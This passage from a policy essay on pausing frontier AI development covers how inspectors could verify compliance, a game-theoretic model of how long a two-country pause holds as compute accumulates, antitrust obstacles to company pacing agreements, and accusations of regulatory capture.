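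Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research, few enough for inspectors to track. He guesses that making such research illegal would reduce the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. But AI systems may soon do most of the research. Copies of an AI are harder to find than human experts, though monitoring the copies would raise fewer legal objections.

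Nobody has tested these mechanisms together on AI, and some aren't ready to use. They also require governments to let foreigners inspect companies and perhaps military sites, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

### An agreement that gets weaker with time

Even good inspections help only if they detect a violation while the other country still has time to respond. Gan studies a pause between two countries with the same structure of rewards as the two companies. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond. A secret advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 32%. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months before the follower could catch up, and inspectors would need to take no more than about 31 months on average to detect a violation.

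Chips keep accumulating during the pause, however, so a follower that breaks the agreement later catches up faster:

| Start of the secret advance | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months |

As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. Once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months in this example, adequate monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. The agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries carry out verified safety research, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries have no reason to sign. The five-year pause between America and China proposed by the AI Futures Project would need much better terms than those in the example.

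Compute growth shortens the time, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer. This is one of the better arguments for combining a pause with a limit on compute growth, since each would make the other easier to maintain.

Gan invented the payoffs without evidence, so the figures in months are only illustrative. The model also leaves out the security countries lose by letting inspectors in. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheats would still escape detection 68% of the time. A government that fears a catastrophe would want a much higher chance of detection and would have to pay for it.

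The example may also be too pessimistic, because it treats losing the lead for a while as a decisive defeat. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the beginning of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower gains much less by cheating.

### Competition law

American companies could break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade, and courts treat a bare agreement to produce less as illegal whatever its purpose. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement the same way, in which case a good safety reason would probably not make it legal. If the court saw the limit as part of a legitimate joint project, it would weigh the benefits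 against the harm to competition.

The legal risk depends heavily on how the companies design their cooperation. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow down with joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. Joint research looks much easier to defend in court, but it gives up the promise to slow down, which was the solution to the race. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

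Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. A federal law setting the limits would be simpler, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another. Companies don't need a waiver to host embedded evaluators, since each can invite them on its own.

Any waiver of the rules against cartels should be narrow, because companies that meet to discuss training limits could easily end up discussing prices or release dates. A government official could attend the meetings and publish the agreed limits, and the waiver could expire unless lawmakers renew it.

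### Protection for the leading companies

Critics suspect this is about profit. Jones reported that in 2025 David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to comply. It also objects that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

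These conflicts of interest are a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the evaluators or write the rules, but they don't show that the rules are wrong. The Future of Life Institute, which sells no AI models, made a stricter demand in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company.

Whether limits protect the leading developers depends on how the limits are designed. A fixed cost for every developer, such as a large compliance department, burdens small companies most, and a licence that newcomers can't realistically obtain protects the leaders even more. A common ceiling on frontier training has the opposite effect, because it restricts only the companies that have reached it.

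A common ceiling still disadvantages customers, who wait longer for better models and may pay more for the ones they have. Companies could keep competing on price, reliability and new uses for models below the ceiling. OpenAI wants many companies to succeed in this way, partly to prevent a concentration of power. A government that shares this aim could track how many developers reach the ceiling each year and change the rules if the number starts to fall.
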